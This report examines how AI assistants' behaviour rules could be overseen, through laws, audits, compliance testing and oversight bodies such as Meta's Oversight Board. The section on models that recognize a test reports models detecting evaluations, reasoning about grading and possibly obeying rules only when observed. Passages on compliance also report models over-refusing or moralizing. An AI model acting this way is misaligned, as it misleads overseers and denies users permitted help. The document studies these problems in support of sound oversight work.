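Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act for data that a very large online platform or search engine does not publish. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. A national regulator vets them and sends the request to the company. A university could apply to study a subject raised by a citizen panel, although the panel itself could not apply.

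The right applies to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and not to chatbots as such. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and the Commission was then examining whether to designate it. Even after a designation, OpenAI could argue that the right does not cover conversations without a web search. The right applies more clearly to Grok where it is part of X, which is a designated platform.

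The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate a model itself if these are not enough. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or supplying false information. The required documents cover the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimize for. This could well include the model's behavior policy.

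The EU's code of practice goes further for the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each of these models that includes its model specification, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. The AI Office may therefore hold more of the seven kinds of record than any other public body. But it must protect confidential information, and no ombudsperson or panel has a right to see its files.

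California already requires something close to a public revision history for a different kind of document. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new text and their reasons. The Act defines these risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not have made OpenAI explain why GPT-4o had started flattering people. Another California law, on companion chatbots, comes closer to everyday behavior. It requires operators to publish how they respond to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

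Employees may be the only people who know about unpublished guidelines and ignored test results. The California Act protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. An engineer who revealed that a company was training its model to favor one party, contrary to its published rules, would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer if they reasonably believed that the company was illegally deceiving consumers.

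New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's labor law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In both states, a company can breach its own model specification without breaking any law, so an employee who reports the breach may have no protection. A law on standing oversight could close this gap by protecting any employee who gives an overseeing body evidence that a model's training contradicts its published rules.

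### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Privacy is the best reason to limit access to conversations. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and transcripts are hard to take back once they spread. The AI Incident Database (2025) records reports that search engines indexed over 100,000 shared chats, which outsiders later scraped, exposing personal identifiers and business data. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes conversations that anyone could read on the Internet Archive. These leaks came from sharing features, not research programs, but if an overseer kept its own copies, those could leak too, and a government could search them for its critics. Raw conversations should therefore stay with the company unless a complainant agrees to share one.

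The privacy argument does not apply to most of the other records. Old versions of a rule, unpublished guidelines, system prompts, dates of changes and test results contain little or no information about users. A company that withholds them on privacy grounds should have to identify the personal data they contain.

Security justifies withholding some information from the public, but much less from an auditor. Anthropic had good reason not to publish how users got around its safeguards, but an auditor could not judge whether the company had responded adequately without knowing those methods.

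Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, such as training methods that were expensive to develop. They have less reason to keep the wording of behavior rules secret, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of theirs and still compete. The case for keeping a deployer's system prompt secret is somewhere in between, because the prompt may reveal an unreleased product.

Technology can protect some secrets during an audit. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which outside organizations tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both sides loaded their material into a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory. The evaluators never received the model, and Google never saw their questions. This protection assumes that the company running the computer does not collude with the maker of its chips. Google owned both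 the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

The public learned little about the model itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, one of the evaluators, gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. An auditor who promises to keep the evidence secret should therefore agree in advance on which conclusions will be public.

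California's rules on redaction are a sensible model for the remaining disputes. A developer may redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. If an auditor could read the full text and publish an opinion on each redaction, a developer would find it harder to call an embarrassing guideline a trade secret.

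## Testing whether a model follows a revised rule

An auditor can read every version of a rule and still not know whether the model follows the latest one. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by changing the specification but not the model's behavior. A panel that got a rule reworded would then have changed nothing for users, and it might never find out without a test.

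### Why new wording may not change the model

Even a developer acting in good faith can release a model that does not follow a revised rule. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, and it can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text. It also cannot cover every situation users raise. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained on letters to American landlords may learn to write letters in English, when the rule was to use the recipient's language. The error would go unnoticed until a user wrote to a landlord who uses another language.

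Sometimes a model fails to follow a rule because the rule conflicts with another in the same document. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. All the OpenAI models tested refused, apparently to stay factually accurate. But under the Model Spec, no topic was off limits and the models were also supposed to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. More training cannot fix this until someone decides which instruction takes priority.

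### A test of the letter rule

In the hypothetical case of the immigrants' letters, the agency wants to know whether the developer's new sentence got the assistant to write in the recipient's language and add a translation for the user.

The agency starts by writing scenarios. The new sentence applies in most of them, as when a Somali speaker in Minneapolis needs a letter to her landlord. Others test whether the assistant applies the sentence where it shouldn't. For example, a Polish speaker in Chicago writing to her grandmother in Kraków should get her letter in Polish. The agency keeps some scenarios secret so that the developer cannot train on them.

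The agency then gives the same scenarios to the old and new models, with the same system prompt and settings. Suppose the old model gets 120 of 300 wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, including 10 that the old one got right. The change has mostly worked, and the agency should read those 10 new failures first. It could not have identified them without the old model, so the developer has to keep that model available until the test is over.

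Another model can grade the answers cheaply if it receives the rule, the conversation and a note on what counts as correct. The agency should not tell the grader which model wrote which answer. Bilingual people then grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. The agency needs to know what share of the wrong answers the grader caught, not just how often its verdicts matched people's. Because 270 of the new model's 300 answers are correct, a grader that passed every answer would still match people's verdicts 90% of the time.

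Finally, the agency checks for side effects on other rules. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage or moralize too much. Gains can also disappear in later versions. On difficult conversations about violent wrongdoing, OpenAI scored GPT-5.1 Instant at 0.921, GPT-5.2 Instant at 0.959 and GPT-5.3 Instant at 0.925, though some of the differences may be due to chance. Checking more rules also produces more false alarms. If the agency checks 225 rules for a decline and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect about 11 false alarms even if nothing has changed. It should therefore retest any apparent decline with new scenarios before complaining to the developer.

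### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

OpenAI has built a test of this kind for its whole specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test compliance with 225 clauses. In one, a business has told the assistant to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from; the assistant should still give only one.

Researchers used models to help write the conversations and grading notes, then reviewed all of them. They also checked each note against sample answers that people had labeled compliant or not. The grader is GPT-5 Thinking, which also ranked answers in OpenAI's public input study. It scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and the note. An answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7.

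| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be chance, although OpenAI changed some rules after training the older models. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance, since the test used only 596 conversations.

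Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight rules by importance or by how often they come up. The conversations are also simple, contain no images, and include no attempts to trick the model. The larger problem for an overseer is that each clause gets fewer than three conversations on average, though OpenAI plans to add more. The test can show that a new model follows the Spec better overall, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one revised sentence took effect.

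### What outsiders have found

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests a minimum standard, that a company's model should follow the company's own rules when the same model is the judge. It tested 16 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 2,360 prompts. Judged this way, Anthropic's model followed the company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, so the models' bias toward their own answers probably explains little of the result.

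Google's score is the least meaningful because the rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot described in 2022, and Chan says it is unclear whether they apply to Google's current models. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts likely to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so the other scores, such as Claude's 18% rate of rule-breaking, don't measure how often models break rules in everyday conversations.

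Zhang and colleagues tested models more systematically, generating over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then checked five of the OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, at least one of the five failed to comply 24% of the time, and all five failed 1.1% of the time. For requests where the five had given very different answers, these figures rose to 82% and 5.1%. They found that when every model fails, the rule is often contradictory or unclear, so an overseer could use the method to find rules that need rewriting.

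The graders also disagreed. Given the same 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as violations or unclear, o3 flagged 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 37%. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of graders had to object to an answer, but 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. Anyone who publishes a violation rate should therefore say how many graders had to agree.

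The models in both 2025 papers are now several generations old. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent independent evidence. It tested 26 models released up to September 2026, though against its own code rather than a developer's specification. Under the code, chatbots should not encourage people to treat them as human, grow attached to them or keep talking for no good reason. Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and 19 months later Grok 4.7 failed 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model. Across three Claude Opus models, the rate hardly fell between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%. These rates also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the test uses messages that had led older models to break the code.

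Some of the questions had been public since May, so a developer could have trained on them. But Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest failure rates on longer conversations that the researchers had kept secret. Both still failed more than half the time on the requirement to correct users who seem to think they are talking to a person.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution. This is compatible with Claude's results in *EUDAIMONIA*, because a model can closely follow its developer's rules and still break someone else's. To find out whether the developer's rules are good enough, a public body has to write its own standard and test models against it.

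### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the developer fixes the remaining faults and the agency finds no violations in 300 new trials. If the model breaks the rule at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 trials, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a violation.

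The table shows what could still go wrong on a service with a billion users who each have five conversations a week, if the rule applies to one conversation in a thousand. It assumes that a model can run and grade a trial for ten cents and that a person needs two minutes to grade one.

| Trials with no violations | Rate is probably below | Violations per week at that rate | Cost with a model as grader | Time with people as graders |
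|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | $30 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | $300 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | $3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | $30,000 | 10,000 hours |

A small public body could pay for the last row if a model did the grading. Human grading would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person. If the model wrongly flags one good answer in 100, it will flag about 3,000 good answers out of 300,000, along with perhaps three real violations. People could read all the flagged answers in about 100 hours, but they would not see any violations the model had missed.

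The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Rewording 300 scenarios a thousand times each produces 300,000 trials, but they are far from independent. Deliberately hard test sets are good at finding failures, but as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out, their error rates do not represent typical use. An overseer needs a hard set to find faults and a random sample of conversations to estimate how common they are.

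A small oversight body may underestimate how many trials it needs to detect a modest improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 trials with each model.

Testing before release is not enough to catch rare but serious harms. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 relevant conversations has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 300 trials, yet on this service it would occur about 50 times a week. If one in 50 affected users complained, a complaints office would receive about one complaint a week. The body should spend its testing budget on common failures and the worst ones it can foresee, and rely on complaints and samples of real use to find the rest.

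### Models that recognize a test

These tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as with real users. Developers increasingly see signs that models can detect tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its answers would be graded, which appeared to affect its behavior modestly.

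These findings depend largely on what models write while they reason. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this writing, so if it doesn't mention a test, an overseer cannot conclude that it hasn't noticed one. Measuring what models write is also imprecise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared model graders with one researcher's ratings of 65 transcripts, on a ten-point scale of how openly the model showed that it suspected a test. The graders could tell the clearest cases apart but were sometimes several points off on the others.

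There is little reason for a model to treat a landlord's letter differently in a test. The problem is more serious for rules that training enforces heavily, such as a ban on deceiving users, because a model might learn to obey them only when there are signs that it is being observed. The best check is to test the model on real work, so that the test looks like ordinary use. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model. An overseer could ask for the same comparison on ordinary chats, with users' details removed.

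### Who should do the grading

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, trained the models, built the test and supplied the grader, and the grading model also got the highest score. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test with a different grader, though it does not show that the original was biased. Anthropic's test has a similar weakness. In *Constitutional Adherence*, an investigator model generates situations in which following the constitution would mean acting differently from a generic well-behaved model, and each transcript receives a score from −3 to +3. This is a clever way to test whether the document makes a difference, but Anthropic still decides which situations count.

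Even honest developers can publish wrong scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. Chan points out that pressure to report good scores could also lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. When compliance rises, an overseer should therefore check whether the wording of the rules has changed too.

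Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of honest research, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed as graders on 96% of answers. On a smaller sample, each agreed with the majority of three human graders only about 91% of the time. Human graders also disagree. Two graduate students who graded answers for *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave the same score on a five-point scale only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point 95% of the time.

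Whether lay people should judge compliance depends on what is in doubt. Anyone who reads both languages can check whether a letter came with a translation, and a pharmacist should check a dose, but neither kind of knowledge settles whether an answer about rent control was "balanced". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one that contained no false statements. o3 rated the response as compliant with the Spec, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated the omission of established science as inaccurate. A citizen panel has at least as good a claim as either model to decide what "accurate" should mean to the public here.

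The main risk is that panel members would mark down answers they dislike, whatever the rule says. The panel could reduce this risk by voting separately on whether an answer follows the text and whether it is good. Separate votes would have helped in one case in *SpecEval*, where graders marked several models as breaking a rule on preventing imminent harm because the models explained how to perform CPR instead of giving the disclaimer and generic advice the rule called for. Ahmed and colleagues say that the graders read the rule too narrowly and that its wording was imprecise. Most lay people would probably say the answers were good. If they also agreed that the text forbade them, the developer would know to change the text rather than the model.

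If panel members split almost evenly on whether an answer complies, the developer should treat the rule as unclear and count the answer as neither a pass nor a failure. The developer can add the panel's clearer decisions to the grader's instructions as examples, so that a few dozen human judgments guide the grading of thousands of answers.

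## Who runs and pays for the overseeing body

A citizen panel that grades a model's answers needs staff, and an ombudsperson or auditor needs an office and a salary. Whoever provides these can influence what the overseers look into. The provider could be an organization attached to one company, an industry-wide body, or the state.

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about what kind of overseeing body is best. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body that the industry funds and the government supervises, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum. Their plans concern the few most powerful models and the dangers these pose. A body that oversees an assistant's everyday behavior would do different work, but its founders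 would also have to decide who appoints the members, who pays them, and who can close it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the best-documented overseer of a single technology company. Its 20 members are experts from around the world, according to the Oversight Board (2026). Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first co-chairs and picked the other early members with them. The Board now selects new members itself. Meta says it cannot fire members, and that its employees and their spouses cannot join.

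Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members selects a few cases that raise wider problems. Five members study each case and draft a decision, which a majority of the Board must approve. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that they judge Meta against its policies, values and human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the decision on the post. The Board can also recommend a change to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to the recommendation publicly but may refuse it.

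By April 2026, the Board had published more than 200 decisions in just over five years, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta had given it more than $280 million. At 40 decisions and $30 million a year, each decision costs about $750,000, though the money also pays for recommendations and research. Decisions can take months. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Board's trust helped to set up, reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes in one year. The Board is more like a constitutional court than a complaints office, so an AI company that copied it would still need a separate way to handle individual complaints, such as one from the carer whose question about paracetamol went unanswered.

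The Oversight Board's recommendations matter more for AI because they concern rules. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. By the Board's count, Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations "in full or in part", which can include anything from minor to complete adoption. In East Belgium, too, politicians accepted far more recommendations in some form than they accepted unchanged. Meta also decides for itself when it has done enough. It declared one recommendation about reporting complete because it considered its existing reports sufficiently broad and detailed.

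Some of the changes are real, however. On the Board's advice, Meta now gives users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a government reports them for breaking local law. Turner, writing for Meta, reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram within a year. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call the Board far from perfect but argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that its structure could work for AI. They would require irrevocable funding, published reasons for decisions, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. Meta and the Board's members both have an interest in presenting the experiment as a success, but the Board's decisions are public, so anyone can check the reasoning in them.

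The critics' best evidence comes from January 2025, when Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules without consulting the Board. A coalition of more than 250 advocates and fact-checking groups urged the Board's members to resign in protest, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board stayed and criticized the new rules, including their use of the word "transgenderism", but Meta declined to commit to any substantive change (Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*). So although the Board could order Meta to restore or remove a single post, it had no power to stop Meta from changing the rule for billions of others.

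*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, observes that even the case decisions technically bind no one, because the Board has no formal legal authority and exists "at the whim of its creator". In 2024 Meta promised the Board at least $30 million a year for three years. In 2026 it cut the Board's funding and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May 2026, Reuters reported a further $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028.

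Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes. But the trust only protects money that Meta has already paid. Board members who hope for another payment have a reason to avoid displeasing Meta, even if nobody there ever mentions funding. An endowment whose returns covered all running costs would remove this pressure. At a 4% annual return, $30 million a year requires an endowment of $750 million, which a large AI developer could afford as a one-time payment.

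### Could the Board oversee AI assistants?

The Oversight Board wants to oversee AI models, but no AI developer appears to have accepted its authority, and it appears to have decided no case about an assistant's answer. Engadget reported in April 2026 that some AI companies had privately signaled interest. Meta would first have to agree to change the Board's governing documents, and had not done so. Its hesitation is understandable, because Meta staff have briefed Board members for years on confidential systems, and those members would now be advising Meta's competitors. Still, the requirement limits the independence the Board is supposed to have, since it can't work for other companies without its sponsor's permission.

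The Board has begun studying AI models without the companies' agreement. In July 2026 it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving places with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections (EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*). A standing overseer should look for patterns like this. However, no developer had a duty to reply to the Board's findings.

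The Oversight Board has also consulted the public on a white paper about chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds. In the Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Board member Suzanne Nossel objects that Anthropic's constitution gives users no rights and offers no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board told AI companies in an open letter in October 2026 that an oversight body must have a diverse membership and be independent of the companies it oversees.

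The Board's powers would work less well for an AI assistant than for social media. A binding order to restore a post gives its author back what they lost, but a binding order about one answer from an assistant achieves very little, as in the carer's case. Only a change to the rule or the training would help, and under its present design the Board could only recommend one. The founders of an AI version would need to give it at least the power to suspend a rule change or to require the developer to reopen one.

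### Trusts and foundations that control a developer

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that is meant to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board of directors. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but object that its agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that are poorly understood. At OpenAI, a restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with the power to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release, but Just Security points out that its decisions are not public.

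The trust and the foundation have more power over their companies than the Oversight Board has over Meta, but they use it for different purposes. A trustee can help replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Neither body hears complaints from users, has to consult the public before a rule changes, or publishes its reasons for leaving a rule unchanged. The public doesn't choose the trustees either. If Claude began volunteering political opinions, Anthropic's trustees could in theory appoint directors who would stop it, but that is far too drastic a way to change one default.

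A board's strongest powers are also hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Control of a company may let trustees keep it from abandoning public oversight altogether. They could also usefully insist that the company fund an outside body and respond to it, but they cannot do that body's work themselves.

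### Bodies for the whole industry

An industry-wide body does not depend on one company's goodwill and can apply the same procedure to every member. Such bodies have a mixed record in Britain, with different results in advertising and newspapers.

Anyone in Britain can complain about an ad to the Advertising Standards Authority for free. Its council, most of whose members come from outside the advertising industry, rules on disputed cases. The industry writes the code and funds the authority through a levy, usually 0.1% of the cost of advertising space. A separate company collects the money, so the people who judge an advertiser don't know how much it has paid. The authority cannot impose fines, but it can ask publishers to refuse an ad and refer persistent offenders to public enforcement agencies. In 2024 it had almost 34,000 ads changed or withdrawn, most of which it had found through its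 own monitoring. Being able to act without waiting for complaints would be equally important for an AI body.

Self-regulation has worked less well in the British press. In 2009 the Press Complaints Commission looked into phone hacking at the *News of the World* and found no evidence that it went beyond one reporter and a private investigator. The commission had relied heavily on the newspaper's own account, and it withdrew its report in 2011 after evidence emerged that the hacking was more widespread. Its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, can fine a publisher up to £1 million but fined no one in its first decade. Membership is voluntary, and several major papers, including *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, never joined. A regulator that angers a large publisher therefore risks losing both the publisher's fees and its authority over the paper.

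Private oversight of advertising probably works better because companies want someone to stop their rivals' false claims, and because a public authority backs the private body. AI developers would have some of that incentive to police rivals, since more careful companies lose customers when a competitor's assistant flatters users to keep them talking. A law would have to establish the public authority.

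The regulatory model now under discussion in the United States is FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it and generally must join it to deal with the public, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Lawfare traces the idea of a FINRA for AI from an article in April 2026 to a Treasury proposal that summer. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body of their own (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

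Hassabis has proposed an overseeing body that the industry would pay for. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing would later become a condition of entering the US market (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The tests would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. The plan would not help the carer or settle whether an assistant may name the best candidate for a voter. It would also cover only frontier models, which leaves out an older, cheaper model inside a companion app, even though such a model could greatly influence a lonely teenager.

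Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, concludes from finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends self-regulation on the grounds that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. It also notes the criticism that self-regulators are opaque private bodies with powers that belong to government. Speed is an advantage for a body that tests models before release. It is a weaker reason to let the industry decide questions about values, because a developer could reasonably wait a few weeks for the public's answer.

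The largest companies would have most of the money, staff and technical knowledge in an industry body. They could favor rules that they already follow and that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes safeguards for outside evaluators that would suit this body too. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator's pay should not depend on what it finds. Collecting fees in advance by a fixed formula, as the British advertising industry does, would satisfy the last condition.

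Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members pay for it and use it to share information and develop good practice on severe risks. It doesn't take complaints from the public or rule on how a member's assistant behaves.

### What state bodies may do about values

Of the possible hosts, only a state can give an overseer legal authority over companies that would prefer not to take part. So far, states have used their AI bodies mainly for safety and security.

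The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many worked on research, funding and policy. It can demand documents and press developers to reduce systemic risks. The code of practice names four of these: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Office could therefore act against a model that manipulated people on a large scale. It has no general power or electoral mandate to decide how warm an assistant should be or what counts as a balanced answer about rent control.

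CAISI, a US government office, evaluates AI models under agreements with their developers. According to The Decoder, companies that have agreed to submit models before release include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed up in 2024. Congress set aside up to $10 million that year for CAISI's predecessor. CAISI cannot order a company to change a behavior policy, but it has examined political content. In 2025 it tested how often models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated Chinese government narratives. Such testing is legitimate and could cover any government's narratives, including those of the United States.

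Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified test of cyber abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Secrecy is defensible when the subject is hacking, but a body that has to explain to the public why it approved a rule about political speech could not work in secret. The White House says it is not overseeing all new models (Newsday). In September, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as keeping the United States on a path of self-regulation.

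The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger budget, about £66 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff. It too depends on companies' cooperation. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has still studied how well chatbots persuade people on political issues. Its staff could test whether a model follows a revised rule, but someone else would have to decide whether the rule is good.

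### Protecting a state body from the government

The British and American institutes both changed their names and priorities in 2025 without a new law. A minister who can do that can also tell an overseer to look for one party's idea of bias. This is more dangerous with AI assistants than with most products, because a government that influences their answers influences what millions of people hear about it. A company under pressure may also comply before anyone gives a formal order. Axios reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in 2026, and that the company negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure.

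Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that AI companies need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. But private standards leave the companies' influence in place, and democracies have some experience funding institutions that politicians are not supposed to run.

German public broadcasting is a useful precedent because it also concerns political speech. In 2009, conservative politicians on the administrative council of the broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on such councils. Churches, unions, employers and other groups fill most of the rest. A body overseeing AI could adopt the same limit and choose the remaining members partly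 by lottery, so that established groups do not take the politicians' place.

Households pay for Germany's public broadcasters through a fee, and an independent commission calculates how much the broadcasters need. The sixteen states must approve any increase. Saxony-Anhalt blocked one in 2020, but the Constitutional Court put it into effect the following year. A levy on AI developers could work similarly, with a rate written into law and an independent commission to calculate how much the overseeing body needs. The levy would be harder for a government to cut than an annual grant, though a legislature could still repeal it.

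Long, staggered terms limit one government's control over an overseeing body. Suppose the body has nine members who each serve nine years, and one seat becomes vacant every year. A government in office for four years fills four seats, one short of a majority. If members served three-year terms, it could replace all nine. But with longer terms, a poorly chosen member also stays for nine years, and members' knowledge of AI may become dated. Fixed terms also protect members only if courts enforce them. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, despite a 90-year-old precedent that was supposed to prevent this.

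### What the work would cost

In the earlier example of 5,000 complaints a week, any of these hosts could run the body for about $19 million a year by investigating a random sample of 200 complaints a week. That would cover 29 caseworkers at $150,000 each with overheads (about $4.4 million), 30 engineers and researchers at $400,000 each ($12 million), and a citizen panel ($3 million). Investigating every complaint would take more than 700 caseworkers, who would cost at least $105 million a year. Running 300,000 automated trials of a revised rule would add only $30,000 each time.

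The budget of about $19 million is less than Meta's 2024 pledge to the Oversight Board and about twice what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor. A levy at the advertising rate of 0.1% would raise that amount from $19 billion of annual sales. OpenAI alone had revenue of roughly $13 billion in 2025. The salaries in the budget are guesses, and engineers who can earn several times as much from a developer may not stay. Some will take jobs at the companies they have been inspecting, and others may be lenient with a company they hope to work for. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would also make the jobs harder to fill.

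### The case for several bodies

| | One company | Whole industry | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Meta's Oversight Board | Advertising Standards Authority, FINRA | EU AI Office, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute |
| Who appoints members | The company at first, then the body itself | Member companies, often with seats for outsiders | Ministers or senior officials, unless a law shares out the seats |
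| Who pays | The company, through a trust | All members, through fees or a levy | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory levy |
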